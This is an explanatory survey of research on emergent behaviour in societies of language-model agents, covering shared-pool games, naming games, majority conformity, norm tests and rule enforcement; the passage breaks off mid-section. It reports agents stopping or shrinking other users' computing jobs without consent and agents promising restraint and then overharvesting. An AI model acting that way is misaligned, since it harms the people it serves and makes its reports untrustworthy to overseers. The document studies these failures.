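# Emergent behaviour in societies of AI agents, and governing their interactions with explicit knowledge and rules

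## Agents, societies and rules: the background

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by perceiving its surroundings and acting on them for some time without step-by-step instructions. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) applies the term to anything from a heating controller to a self-driving car. In a language-model agent, a large language model makes the decisions, usually with the help of a stored memory and tools such as a web browser or a payment account.

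A group of agents forms a society when its members act on a shared environment and through it affect one another. Ten programs that bid for the same advertising slot are a society, since each bid changes what the others must pay, but ten programs that each sort a different person's mail are not. The members need not share an owner or a goal. *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, by Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, calls such a system open when outsiders cannot inspect how the members work, the members may not share a measure of overall benefit, and nobody can predict their interactions. In an open system, some members will break the rules, by mistake or on purpose, and the rules can refer only to behaviour that others can observe.

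In June 2026, 239 residents of a temporary community in California each brought their own AI agent for four weeks, according to the Chinese news report *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (Huxiu, 2026). The agents looked for people their owners might like to meet, exchanged information with those people's agents, and proposed 572 meetings, of which both parties accepted 147. They also wrote 469 forum posts and, unprompted, drafted a charter for their own conduct. Each owner could instruct their own agent but not the other 238. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) point out in *Guardrails Between Agents* that no party in such a setting can rely on the safeguards that other parties have put on their agents.

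### The individual and the group

An emergent outcome is a group-level pattern that arises from interaction between agents and that nobody could infer from any one agent alone. Darius and colleagues distinguish the micro level, which is the behaviour of the components, from the macro level, which is the behaviour of the whole system. They warn that good behaviour at the micro level does not always produce good behaviour at the macro level.

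The best-known early demonstration is *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which populated a simulated town called Smallville with 25 language-model agents. Each agent started with a paragraph of biography, recorded what it observed, and used that record to plan its day. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at a café. After two days of game time, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party, and the researchers could trace the news to particular conversations in the agents' memories. Five of the twelve invited agents came. Over the same two days, the share of pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from 16.7% to 74%.

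How much of this behaviour was emergent is open to dispute. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of such simulations, accepts a collective pattern as emergent only if it comes from the agents' interaction and not from the experimenter's design. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that these models learned from human writing and may simply reproduce familiar patterns from it. In Smallville, the party came from an instruction, and the model could have learned what people do on Valentine's Day from its training text. The way news of the party spread through the town is a better candidate for emergence.

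Firmer evidence comes from comparing how agents running on the same model behave in different groups. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, each with ten agents and the same rules and starting conditions. Four of the towns each ran all their agents on a single model, a different one in each town, and the fifth mixed all four models. Agents running on a given model behaved differently in the mixed town than in the town where every agent ran on that model. The published figures describe one representative run per town, though repeated runs took the same general course.

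### The shared pool

A much smaller world makes the gap between individual and group easy to compute. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five agents draw on a common stock of 100 units. In the fishing version, a unit is a ton of fish and a round is a month. Each round, the agents privately choose how much to take, then take it simultaneously. The amounts then become public, and the agents can talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to a maximum of 100. If the stock falls below 5, it never recovers.

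Piatti and colleagues define the sustainability threshold as the largest total harvest that leaves the next round's stock no smaller than this one's. The stock left after each harvest doubles, so if *h* is the stock and *x* the harvest, the condition is 2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*, or *x* ≤ *h*/2. From a full pool of 100 units, the five agents can take 10 each every round without depleting it. If they take 15 each, they harvest 75 and leave 25, which grows to 50. When they try to take 75 again, they empty the pool.

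| Stock at the start of round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five take 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Four take 10, one takes 15 | 100 | 90 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| All five want 15 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent alone at the pool could take 15 units every round without doing any harm, because 85 would remain and the pool would refill to 100. Three such agents could also carry on indefinitely, but four would take 60 units in total and the stock would begin to shrink. Testing a single agent would therefore not show that the same behaviour ruins a larger group.

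The middle row shows why restraint is hard to keep up. After three rounds, the agent that takes 15 units a round holds 45 and its neighbours hold 30 each, so an agent gains from overuse while the pool lasts, but that is not long. When all five want 15, each ends with about 25 units in total, less than each would have had by the third round with restraint. Even a wholly selfish agent therefore has a reason to hold back, provided it looks far enough ahead and trusts the others to hold back too.

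The best model of 2024 sustained the stock for all twelve rounds in 53.3 per cent of runs. Far stronger models have since replaced it, but researchers still use the environment. For example, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it with groups of three and five agents.

### Facts, rules and conclusions

To govern the pool by rules, someone has to write down what happened and what ought to happen in a form that a machine can process. This is called knowledge representation. Inference derives new facts from the recorded ones. For example, suppose the record contains the fact that agent B took 15 units in round 1, and the rule that any agent taking more than 10 units in a round has exceeded the quota for that round. A program can then conclude that B exceeded the quota in round 1, although nobody entered that conclusion.

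Hollander and Wu (2011), in *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems*, describe the usual components: rules that each pair a condition with an action, a working memory that holds the current facts, and an inference engine that matches the rules against the facts. Darius and colleagues stress that this design separates the knowledge from the mechanism that processes it. If the quota drops from 10 to 5, an engineer can edit one rule without changing the engine. The same facts and rules will generally yield the same conclusion every time, and the engine can show which fact and rule produced it.

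A language model offers no such assurance, and Smallville showed what can go wrong when knowledge stays implicit. Some agents walked into an occupied one-person dormitory bathroom, because dormitory bathrooms usually hold several people. Others entered shops after closing time. Park and colleagues proposed adding the missing fact to the description of the place, for instance by calling it a "one-person bathroom". The agent then has the fact, but its decision still depends on how the model interprets the description. An inference engine is limited too, because it can only work from the record. If no log shows B's 15 units, the rules cannot detect them, and concluding that B broke the quota does not by itself return any units to the pool.

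### Conventions, norms and institutions

A convention is a shared way of acting that each agent follows because the others do, although another way would work equally well. For example, the five agents might always speak in alphabetical order after the harvest, when they could just as easily use reverse order. A norm is a standard that agents expect each other to meet. If the agents come to treat 10 units as the proper share and rebuke anyone who takes 12, they are upholding a norm, even though each of them gives something up by obeying it. Tests are needed to distinguish such a norm from a habit.

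In formal systems, the word "norm" has a narrower meaning. It refers to an explicit obligation, permission or prohibition, such as a line in the rule base that forbids taking more than 10. Hollander and Wu trace the two uses to different origins. An authority can impose a norm, or a norm can emerge from regularities in the agents' behaviour. In either case, they insist that an agent must be able to break the norm. They consider this an advantage because violations can lead a society to a better rule.

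An institution is a system of rules that gives certain acts a meaning they would otherwise lack. Artikis and colleagues use the example of a chairperson who bangs a table with a mallet. The bang counts as closing the meeting only if the person holding the mallet has the power to close it. At the pool, a message containing the number 10 counts as a claim if a member sends it while the round is open. The existence of the claim is an institutional fact, because it holds only because of the rules. Institutional power is the standing to create such facts.

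Artikis and colleagues distinguish this power from physical capability and from permission. In the pool, agent B may be physically able to send a message asking for 15 units. It may also have the power to make that message a valid claim, so that the units change hands. The claim may still be forbidden. A rule book that did not separate the three could not describe the most common kind of offence, a valid act that the agent was not permitted to perform.

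The designers of a norm must decide how to make agents follow it. Regimentation makes the forbidden act impossible. For example, the pool's software refuses to transmit any request above 10, or accepts the message but treats it as void. Under enforcement, B gets the 15 units, but the log records the violation and B faces a consequence, perhaps exclusion from the next round. Hyland-Wood and colleagues study much the same choice, between what they call prevention and deterrence. Some norms can only be enforced, such as the duty to return a library book within two weeks, which Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre mention in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*.

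Where both methods are available, people commonly assume that regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient, though Grossi and colleagues complain that few have examined this assumption formally. In a simple example, four agents sit out a round, so the fifth could take 50 units without harm, but software with a fixed limit of 10 would waste the other 40. Under enforcement, the agent could take all 50 and the group could waive the penalty. But penalties can be hard to set. An agent that faces permanent exclusion after one offence loses nothing more by committing a second before the ban takes effect.

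### From hand-coded agents to language models

The study of emergence and the design of rules for agents both predate language models. Social scientists built computer models in which many simple agents interact, and looked for patterns in the group as a whole. *Growing Artificial Societies*, a 1996 book by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, helped to give this field its name. Computer scientists worked on controlling agents. From 1992 Yoav Shoham, Moshe Tennenholtz and others studied social laws, which are restrictions on agents' behaviour set before the society starts running. Around 2000 Marc Esteva and colleagues began to specify electronic institutions, which apply roles and rules while the society runs. Researchers on normative multi-agent systems held their first workshop in 2005 and agreed on a definition in which agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms. In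 2007 they agreed on a broader definition that also covered how a system communicates, detects, changes and enforces norms. The agents remained simple. According to *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), modellers had to encode every social tendency by hand, down to whom an agent talks to and what it remembers.

Language models removed that constraint, and simulations grew quickly after Smallville. In 2024, Project Sid placed large populations of agents in the game Minecraft, where they took up specialised roles. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) reports on AI Village, where 15 agents, each with its own computer, had been working for 435 days. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes a simulated town of 100 agents. Each run covered two simulated weeks, and the full dataset contains 2.44 million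 decisions. The largest simulations now involve up to a million agents. Methods have not improved as quickly as the simulations have grown. *The PIMMUR Principles* found that 91.1 per cent of the studies it audited broke at least one of its conditions for a valid result. At first, most rules were also stated to the agents without being enforced. Akkil and colleagues told the agents of Emergence World that theft, violence and arson were forbidden, but, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues note, reporting a crime had no effect. One of the five towns recorded no crimes, while another lost all its inhabitants within four days amid violence and arson. In November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues published the results of rebuilding the town with rules enforced by software, combining the older work on norms with the newer work on language-model agents.

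### The order of the work

Sustaining the shared pool starts with observing it, since a falling stock may be the only sign that something is wrong. The next step is to find the cause, because five agents that misjudge how fast the pool regrows need a different remedy from four careful agents and one greedy one. Before anyone can write a rule, the agents need a common record of the stock and of each harvest, in terms they all interpret the same way. Several rules might work, such as a quota, a rota or a rest for the pool every other round, so somebody has to choose among them and decide how to enforce the choice. The agents also need a way to revise the rules when conditions change. If a drought cuts the stock to 50, five agents that each obey a fixed quota of 10 will empty the pool in one round without breaking any rule. The final step is to test whether the arrangement survives pressure.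 Piatti and colleagues tested this by introducing a newcomer intent on its own profit to four agents that had spent three rounds settling into cooperation. The share of runs in which the pool survived fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent.

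## Recognising conventions and norms that nobody designed

If the five agents at the shared pool always speak in alphabetical order, they may have copied one another, they may each have adopted the order independently because names in their training text are usually listed alphabetically, or they may be rebuking anyone who speaks out of turn. An observer who sees only the order cannot tell which of these explains it. Researchers have studied this problem in much simpler settings, where the options are equally good and what matters is whether the agents make the same choice.

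### The naming game

The naming game models how a group can settle on a word without a dictionary or a leader. In its classic form, which *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) uses as a benchmark, each agent keeps a list of the words it has encountered. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker offers a word to a randomly chosen listener. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it to its list. The number of steps to full agreement grows as *N*^(3/2), where *N* is the number of agents, so a group four times as large needs about eight times as many steps.

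Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put language models in place of these fixed rules. Science Advances published the study in 2025. In the standard version, 24 agents start with empty memories and play as follows:

1. The program draws two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of ten letters in random order, and a record of its own last five meetings: what it chose, what its partner chose, and the points that followed.
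3. Each picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the result to both memories, drops anything older than five meetings, and draws another pair.

The prompt never mentions a group, so an agent has a reason to match the partner it meets but no reason to seek agreement among all 24 agents.

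Ashery and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one model per group. Groups of every model still came to use a single letter. Most early meetings failed, then several letters were about equally popular until one quickly took over. All but the Llama 2 groups had a shared convention by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents needed about as many rounds, and groups that chose among all 26 letters also reached agreement.

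*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argues that agents that seem to develop a convention may be reproducing published research on conventions. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules of the game to 14 models and asked whether the setup reminded them of anything. Most recognised a coordination game and knew that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer predicted that the whole group would converge. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) counters that groups of different models favour different letters, which is hard to explain by a shared memory of the literature. An agent also cannot work out which letter to pick just from knowing the game.

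However, agents could converge because they already share a preference for certain names. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game on twelve smaller open-weight models, and ten formed conventions. At first every agent saw the ten names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, seven of the eight models tested this way still converged in every run, but they took roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents converge largely because they start with similar preferences among the names, and that they negotiate more without the common order. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list from the start, so a common order cannot explain their result.

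The outcome can also depend on details that carry no information about the game. When Bin Tareaf presented the agent's persona as a table instead of a sentence, the share of runs in which one model, Phi-3, formed a convention fell from 90 per cent to zero. A single run, whether it fails or succeeds, is therefore weak evidence about what agents in general will do.

### Biases that appear only in the group

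If ten letters are equally good, each should become the group's convention in about one run in ten. In the experiments of Ashery and colleagues, some letters did so far more often than others. This was partly because agents overwhelmingly chose the letter A, when it was on the list, before interacting with any others. When A was left out, individual Llama 2 and Claude agents showed no detectable preference in their first choice, but their groups still favoured particular letters.

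To find out where this bias came from, the researchers cut the list to Q and M and traced the choices of a Llama 3.1 agent from one meeting to the next. Its first choice was M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. After a match it kept the same letter in more than 99 per cent of cases, and after a mismatch it switched to its partner's letter in about 97 per cent. Two agents that fail to match therefore tend to swap letters, which leaves the total for each letter almost unchanged.

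The agents begin to favour M at the third meeting. An agent that has played M against Q and then Q against M, failing both times, next picks M with a probability of 0.848. If the model treated the letters alike, it would pick Q just as often after the mirror-image history, but it does so with a probability of only 0.451. Across the most likely histories, M's share rises to 56.3 per cent. Other agents then meet M more often in successful rounds, which strengthens it further. A test of single agents with empty memories would have missed this bias, because it depends on the agents' past interactions.

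Group size changes the strength of the effect, and sometimes its direction. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words given every one of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five meetings. These probabilities let them simulate groups of many thousands of agents without calling the language model at every step. They checked the simulations against runs that did call the model. Interaction sometimes amplified a preference that individual agents already had, sometimes created one where they had none, and sometimes reversed one. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

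Chance has less influence on which convention a group adopts as the group grows. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the probability of settling on "African" was 0.599 with three agents, 0.720 with ten, 0.981 with a hundred and practically 1 with a thousand. Above some threshold size, every run that reaches agreement ends on the same word. That threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. A pilot with a dozen agents may therefore settle on different conventions in different runs, even when a large deployment would always settle on the same one.

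### Following the majority

In the naming game, an agent knows only its own recent partners. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2026), each agent sees all the others. The agents start evenly divided between two opinions with meaningless names, such as "k" and "z". The program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of the other agents and their current opinions, and prompts it to choose an opinion to support. It records the answer and picks another agent. The prompt doesn't tell the agent to agree with the others, and the agent remembers nothing from earlier turns.

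In groups of 50, with each agent choosing about ten times, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent's choice depends on the division of opinion it sees. They describe that division by

*m* = (*N*₊ − *N*₋) / *N*,

where *N*₊ and *N*₋ are the numbers of agents supporting each opinion. An even split gives *m* = 0, and unanimity gives 1 or −1. The probability that the next agent supports the first opinion is then close to

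*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and *β* is the majority force. At *β* = 0 the agent chooses at random, and the larger *β* is, the more reliably it joins the majority. The curve fitted every model in the study except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities.

The same formula appears in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, where each atom carries a tiny magnet, called a spin, that points up or down and is pulled by the average of all the others. Heat makes the spins flip at random, while at low temperatures they line up. The majority force acts as an inverse temperature, so a group of agents with a high *β* behaves like a cold magnet. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) gives a general reason why such a simple description can work. When every agent reacts to the same group-wide figure, the group's average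 is enough to predict its behaviour, and the error shrinks as the group grows. This approximation fails when agents see only their neighbours.

Suppose, for example, that 30 of 50 agents support k and 20 support z, so that *m* = 0.2, and let *β* be 2. Then tanh(0.4) is about 0.38, and the next agent picks k with a probability of 0.69. This is higher than k's present share of 60 per cent, so the lead tends to grow. If *β* were 0.5, the probability would be 0.55 and the lead would tend to shrink. The turning point is *β* = 1, below which no lasting majority forms.

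A lasting majority need not be unanimous. With *β* = 2, k's share stops growing at about 98 per cent, where the probability of choosing k equals the share that already supports it. That leaves an average of one dissenter in a group of 50, which soon switches by chance, but 21 in a group of 1,000, which will almost never all switch at the same time. When nearly everyone agrees, an agent goes against the majority with a probability of about e^(−2*β*), so a group of *N* agents has about *N*e^(−2*β*) dissenters. This number drops below one when *β* exceeds ½ log *N* (natural logarithm). De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the random fluctuations.

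| Group size | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority force needed for unanimity | 1.15 | 1.96 | 2.65 | 3.45 |
| Average number of dissenters if *β* = 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 21 |

Large groups also struggle to agree because, for most models, the majority force *β* weakens as the list of other agents gets longer. A model's limit on group size is the point where the falling *β* meets the rising threshold. This limit is about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, where both values are near 1.7, and about 80 for GPT-4o, where both are near 2.2. GPT-4 Turbo's limit is around 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's limit is unknown because its *β* was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. Groups beyond the limit can still agree in principle, but the expected wait grows exponentially with group size. In one simulation, De Marzo and colleagues split a group of 150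 Llama agents wherever opinions divided and let the parts continue separately, splitting them again until each was small enough to agree. One of the final groups had 25 members.

All of these models date from mid-2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The critical size rose steeply with a model's score on a general knowledge test, so the figures are better read as describing that generation than as limits on current agents. The task was also about as simple as a group decision can be. De Marzo, interviewed in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), described it as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". De Marzo expects goals or rewards to make agreement easier, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not test whether agents can divide up work or resist a majority that is wrong.

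### Overturning a convention

Once a naming-game group has agreed on a convention, it normally keeps it indefinitely. To test how much pressure a convention could withstand, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one letter, then introduced a "committed minority" of agents that always played the other. Experiments with people suggest that a committed minority of about 25 per cent of a group is enough to make the rest switch.

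The language-model groups had no common tipping point. In one condition with Llama 3 70B, a single committed agent in a group of 48 (2 per cent) was enough to change the convention. With Llama 2 70B, it could take 67 per cent. The threshold depended heavily on which letter the group already used. Letters that tended to win from a fresh start were harder to dislodge than those that tended to lose. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started on the weaker letter drifted to the stronger one even without committed agents.

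Bin Tareaf tested minorities of between 10 and 40 per cent and found a similar spread among the smaller models. Of the nine models that formed conventions and went through this test, two tipped at 20 per cent, two at 30 and three at 40, while the other two did not tip even at 40. The figure from human experiments is therefore a poor guide to how many hostile or faulty agents a particular society can withstand.

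A minority may not have to stay for its effect to last. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the majority experiment with nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions that mean something, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. Agents now had leanings of their own, so the researchers added a bias term *h* to the formula:

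*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

A positive *h* means that agents lean towards the first opinion. If *β* is large and *h* is small, a group can stay with the opinion its members do not favour, provided it starts with a big enough majority for that opinion. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met these conditions.

The researchers then added 35 agents with fixed opinions to 50 ordinary Gemma agents on one such pair. The ordinary agents changed sides and did not change back after the 35 had left. On an energy question, where the model's own leaning was strong, even 225 fixed agents moved the group only while they were present. The study's summary refers to "small numbers of adversarial agents", which hardly describes 35 agents in a group of 85 (41 per cent). The lasting change is the more important result, because removing the adversarial agents would not reverse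 it.

### From adoption to norms

All these experiments measure how many agents do the same thing. For a long time, researchers studying normative multi-agent systems used the same measure to identify norms. They took a norm to have emerged when a set share of the population had adopted a behaviour. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) reports that researchers have set this share anywhere between 35 and 100 per cent.

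Whether a group counts as having a norm can depend on the threshold chosen. If there are only two options and the threshold is 35 per cent, a group that is evenly split and has not yet interacted counts as having two norms. In the example above, a group of 200 agents with a majority force of 2 hovers around 98 per cent agreement, so it has a norm at a threshold of 95 per cent and none at 100. A threshold is still useful for deciding when to stop a simulation. Flint and colleagues, for instance, counted a group as having converged once 98 per cent of its recent meetings succeeded.

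The bigger problem is that counting the agents that behave alike doesn't explain why they do. In a dry landscape with one water source, every animal will drink there even if none of them cares where the others drink. Earlier researchers could accept this limitation because they had built their agents and knew what drove them. Nobody knows this in advance for language models, so Anagnou and Salge propose three tests based only on behaviour.

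| Question | What to do | What a "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| Does variation fall? | Follow the behaviour across the group over time | There is no regularity to explain |
| Does the pattern depend on members' reactions? | Remove the agents' means of rewarding or penalising one another | The surroundings, or habits from training, produce the pattern, unless reactions upheld it earlier |
| Do repeated runs settle on different patterns? | Run the society many times from similar starting conditions | The structure of the interaction forces one outcome |

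Reactions can matter only if the agents can affect one another and each has a stake that the others can improve or damage. A stake is something that an agent acts as if it cares about, and Anagnou and Salge make no claim about whether it really does care. They still count a pattern as a norm when it has become second nature and continues without the reactions, as long as members of the same community enforced it in the past.

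The question about repeated runs is for cases where agents pressure one another to conform but could hardly have reached a different outcome. For example, firms that trade shares at high speed must each keep up with their rivals or lose money, so they all push towards the fastest connection that technology allows. No market settles on a slower speed, because the first firm to go faster would take the profits. Anagnou and Salge call this social scaffolding. They contrast it with norms such as which side of the road to drive on, where different communities have settled on different answers, and with learned price collusion, where the final price varies from run to run.

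### The experiments under the three tests

Anagnou and Salge apply their tests to the naming game, and it passes. The group comes to share a letter, so variation falls. When an agent fails to match, its partner loses 50 points, so members have a stake in the outcome and a way to affect it. Different runs end on different letters, although the group's bias limits this variation. The conclusion about members' reactions is based on the rules of the game, not on an experiment that removed the points. Because the experimenters supplied the points, the result shows only that language models can sustain a norm when given a reason to, and provides little evidence about which norms they would form on their own.

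The same model playing the same game can produce a norm in a small group and social scaffolding in a large one. Above the group size threshold that Flint and colleagues measured, every group that agrees settles on the same word, so the pattern fails the test of repeated runs. In some cases, a group that started with the other word would keep using it, but Anagnou and Salge do not count an alternative that no group reaches from similar starting conditions.

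Their other case is a conformity experiment by Zhu and colleagues. A model reads a transcript in which several participants all give the same wrong answer to a question that the model can answer correctly by itself. When it has to answer next, it often gives their answer. This apparent norm of agreeing with the group fails the test of members' reactions, because the other participants are only lines of text. They cannot respond to what the model does, let alone reward or punish it.

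Anagnou and Salge suggest that the model learned the habit from human writing, in which people who disagree with a group often suffer for it. They call it an emulated regularity because humans enforced it on one another and the agents never did. If the agents could reward or punish disagreement, the habit might become the basis for a norm of their own.

The majority experiment of De Marzo and colleagues falls between these two cases. Below the critical size, variation disappears. The formula treats the two meaningless opinions alike, so either can win, and repeated runs should differ. The agents influence one another in both directions, unlike in the transcript experiment. But an agent that dissents loses no points, receives no complaints and will not remember that it dissented. Hiding the other agents' opinions would presumably destroy the agreement, but that would show only that the agents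 use the information. On this evidence, the group has a convention, since its members follow one another's choices, but it does not have a norm.

When the opinions are meaningful, runs that start from similar conditions can all end the same way. Gemma groups that started evenly divided between gender self-identification and biological sex classification always moved to self-identification. They stayed with biological sex classification only if a large majority held it at the start.

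To apply these tests to the shared pool, suppose that the five agents' harvests converge on 10 units each. An investigator stops publishing individual harvests and closes the discussion, so that no agent can single out another for blame. If the agents still take 10, each may simply have calculated the sustainable share from the rate of regrowth. They may also have learned the habit from earlier rebukes, so the investigator would have to check the past discussions. The investigator then runs the pool again with fresh groups. If every group arrives at 10, the regrowth rule probably determines the number. The evidence for a norm would be stronger if one group shared the catch equally, another let its members rest in turn, and each group objected when a member departed from the group's arrangement.

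For societies already in operation, Anagnou and Salge suggest reconstructing a past state from the logs, replaying it with the channels for reward and punishment disabled, and checking whether the pattern persists. They also say investigators should measure what agents do rather than what they say, because a language-model agent may apologise for taking 15 units, promise to take 10, and then take 15 again.

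## Finding the causes of harmful group outcomes

The decline in the shared pool looks much the same whether the agents have misjudged how fast it regrows, one agent is greedy, or each agent is waiting for another to propose a limit. An investigator can distinguish these explanations by changing one feature of the setting at a time and rerunning it.

A list of known patterns helps people decide what to change first. Darius and colleagues compiled one from earlier studies and two invented scenarios, an electricity grid and a welfare system in which AI agents interact. Their patterns include trading agents that follow one another, sellers that keep prices high without agreeing to, and agents that start communicating in ways nobody planned. Scenarios can only suggest causes, so evidence for them has to come from experiments and records of real agent societies.

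### Overusing a shared resource

Most of the fifteen models that Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024 never sustained the pool for twelve rounds, and several collapsed it in the first. To find the reason, the researchers removed the discussion between harvests, and overuse rose by 22 per cent among the better models. When they added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the pool would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, it lasted four rounds longer on average. Asked in isolation how much to take, even the best models chose a sustainable amount only about 30 per cent of the time. Poor foresight therefore explains much of the collapse. Because the added sentence both reminded agents to consider the others and gave them a limit, its effect cannot show whether they had ignored one another or miscalculated.

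Newer models do better, but they still fail often. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them in a harsher version of the game, where each agent needs 7 units a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings cannot cover them. When the agents could talk but not make binding rules, 72.5 per cent of runs lasted all twelve rounds, and 52.5 per cent did so without anyone starving. Scarcity cannot explain the failures, since five agents need 35 units a round and a full pool can supply 50. When the pool's capacity was allowed to shrink to 56, the sustainable harvest fell to 28. Only 20 per cent of those runs lasted all twelve rounds, all of them with at least one agent starving.

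The distribution of power also affects group outcomes. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studies four agents that share a pool of 120 units, which doubles after each round. Each agent can take up to 30 units. It earns one point for every 3 units it takes, plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. An agent that takes another 3 units therefore gains 1 point and loses 0.75, while the other three agents lose 0.75 each.

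When all four agents chose at the same time, GPT-5, o3 and three other models sustained the pool in all five runs, and o4-mini did so in two. Borah then let one agent, the "boss", choose after seeing what the others had taken. While the boss had the same limit of 30 units, GPT-5 still sustained the pool in every run, but o3 did so in two and GPT-4o-mini in none. When Borah removed the boss's limit, GPT-5 failed in every run, although GPT-4o still sustained the pool. Five runs per model is a small sample, but groups that had sustained the pool as equals failed when only the order and limits of the harvest changed.

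Agents that reason alike can also leave resources unused. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that choose between two services, A with room for six jobs and B with room for two. In one condition, the agents received a record showing that A had recently completed a job, and in all 24 runs with the model Haiku, all nine chose A, so three jobs failed while B went unused. Switching to B would have raised one agent's chance of success from six in nine to certainty.

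Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, call this kind of problem the symmetry trap. If *N* agents choose independently among *K* targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different targets is at most

(1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

If five agents each pick one of five targets at random, the chance that they all pick different targets is less than 4 per cent. Asking each agent to predict the others helps little, because copies of the same agent tend to arrive at the same plan. Yuan and colleagues had each agent work out a division of labour from what everyone could see, then take the part that matched its publicly known role. In the pool game, this raised the total gain to 400, compared with 207 when agents tried to predict one another.

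### Separate agents for separate users

The agents at the pool all start with the same instructions, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that each work for a different person. Its 77 scenarios cover four settings: researchers who share a computing budget, programmers who need to merge code before a deadline, patients who need urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups that place a joint order or booking. In each, the study compares a team of one agent per user with a single coordinator that serves everybody.

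Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With the computing budget, Claude Opus 5 teams achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result if they could exchange messages and 7 per cent if they could not, against 64 per cent for an Opus 5 coordinator. Part of the reason was that many agents did nothing. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent, although the larger teams also faced different scenarios. With an added team lead that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

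A lead made almost no difference to group orders and bookings. There, one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication, and the agent that placed the order often did so before reading it. Somebody had sent the request to that agent in at least 94 per cent of completed team runs, but it was in the agent's view at the decisive moment in only 47 to 67 per cent. To test this explanation, Paliskara and colleagues reran the episodes in which Opus 5 teams had failed:

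| Change before the rerun | Share of reruns that honoured the request |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% |
| The agent must read its messages before ordering | 73.1% |

Without the unchanged rerun, the lead would seem to have repaired nearly half of the failures, even though almost as many were repaired by chance alone.

At the clinic, Opus 5 teams handled 81.0 per cent of cases successfully without direct messages, but only 69.5 per cent with them. Many agents had the facts they needed but offered a later appointment instead of moving a routine patient. With firmer booking instructions, the messaging teams reached 95.3 per cent and overtook the coordinator (84.3 per cent). Their main problem was therefore not a lack of communication.

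A good group score can also hide harm to individual users. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher.

### Diffusion of responsibility

People are less likely to deal with a problem when others could do it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in teams of nine agents that share a goal. A manager divides up the work, and eight programmers each write one part of a program.

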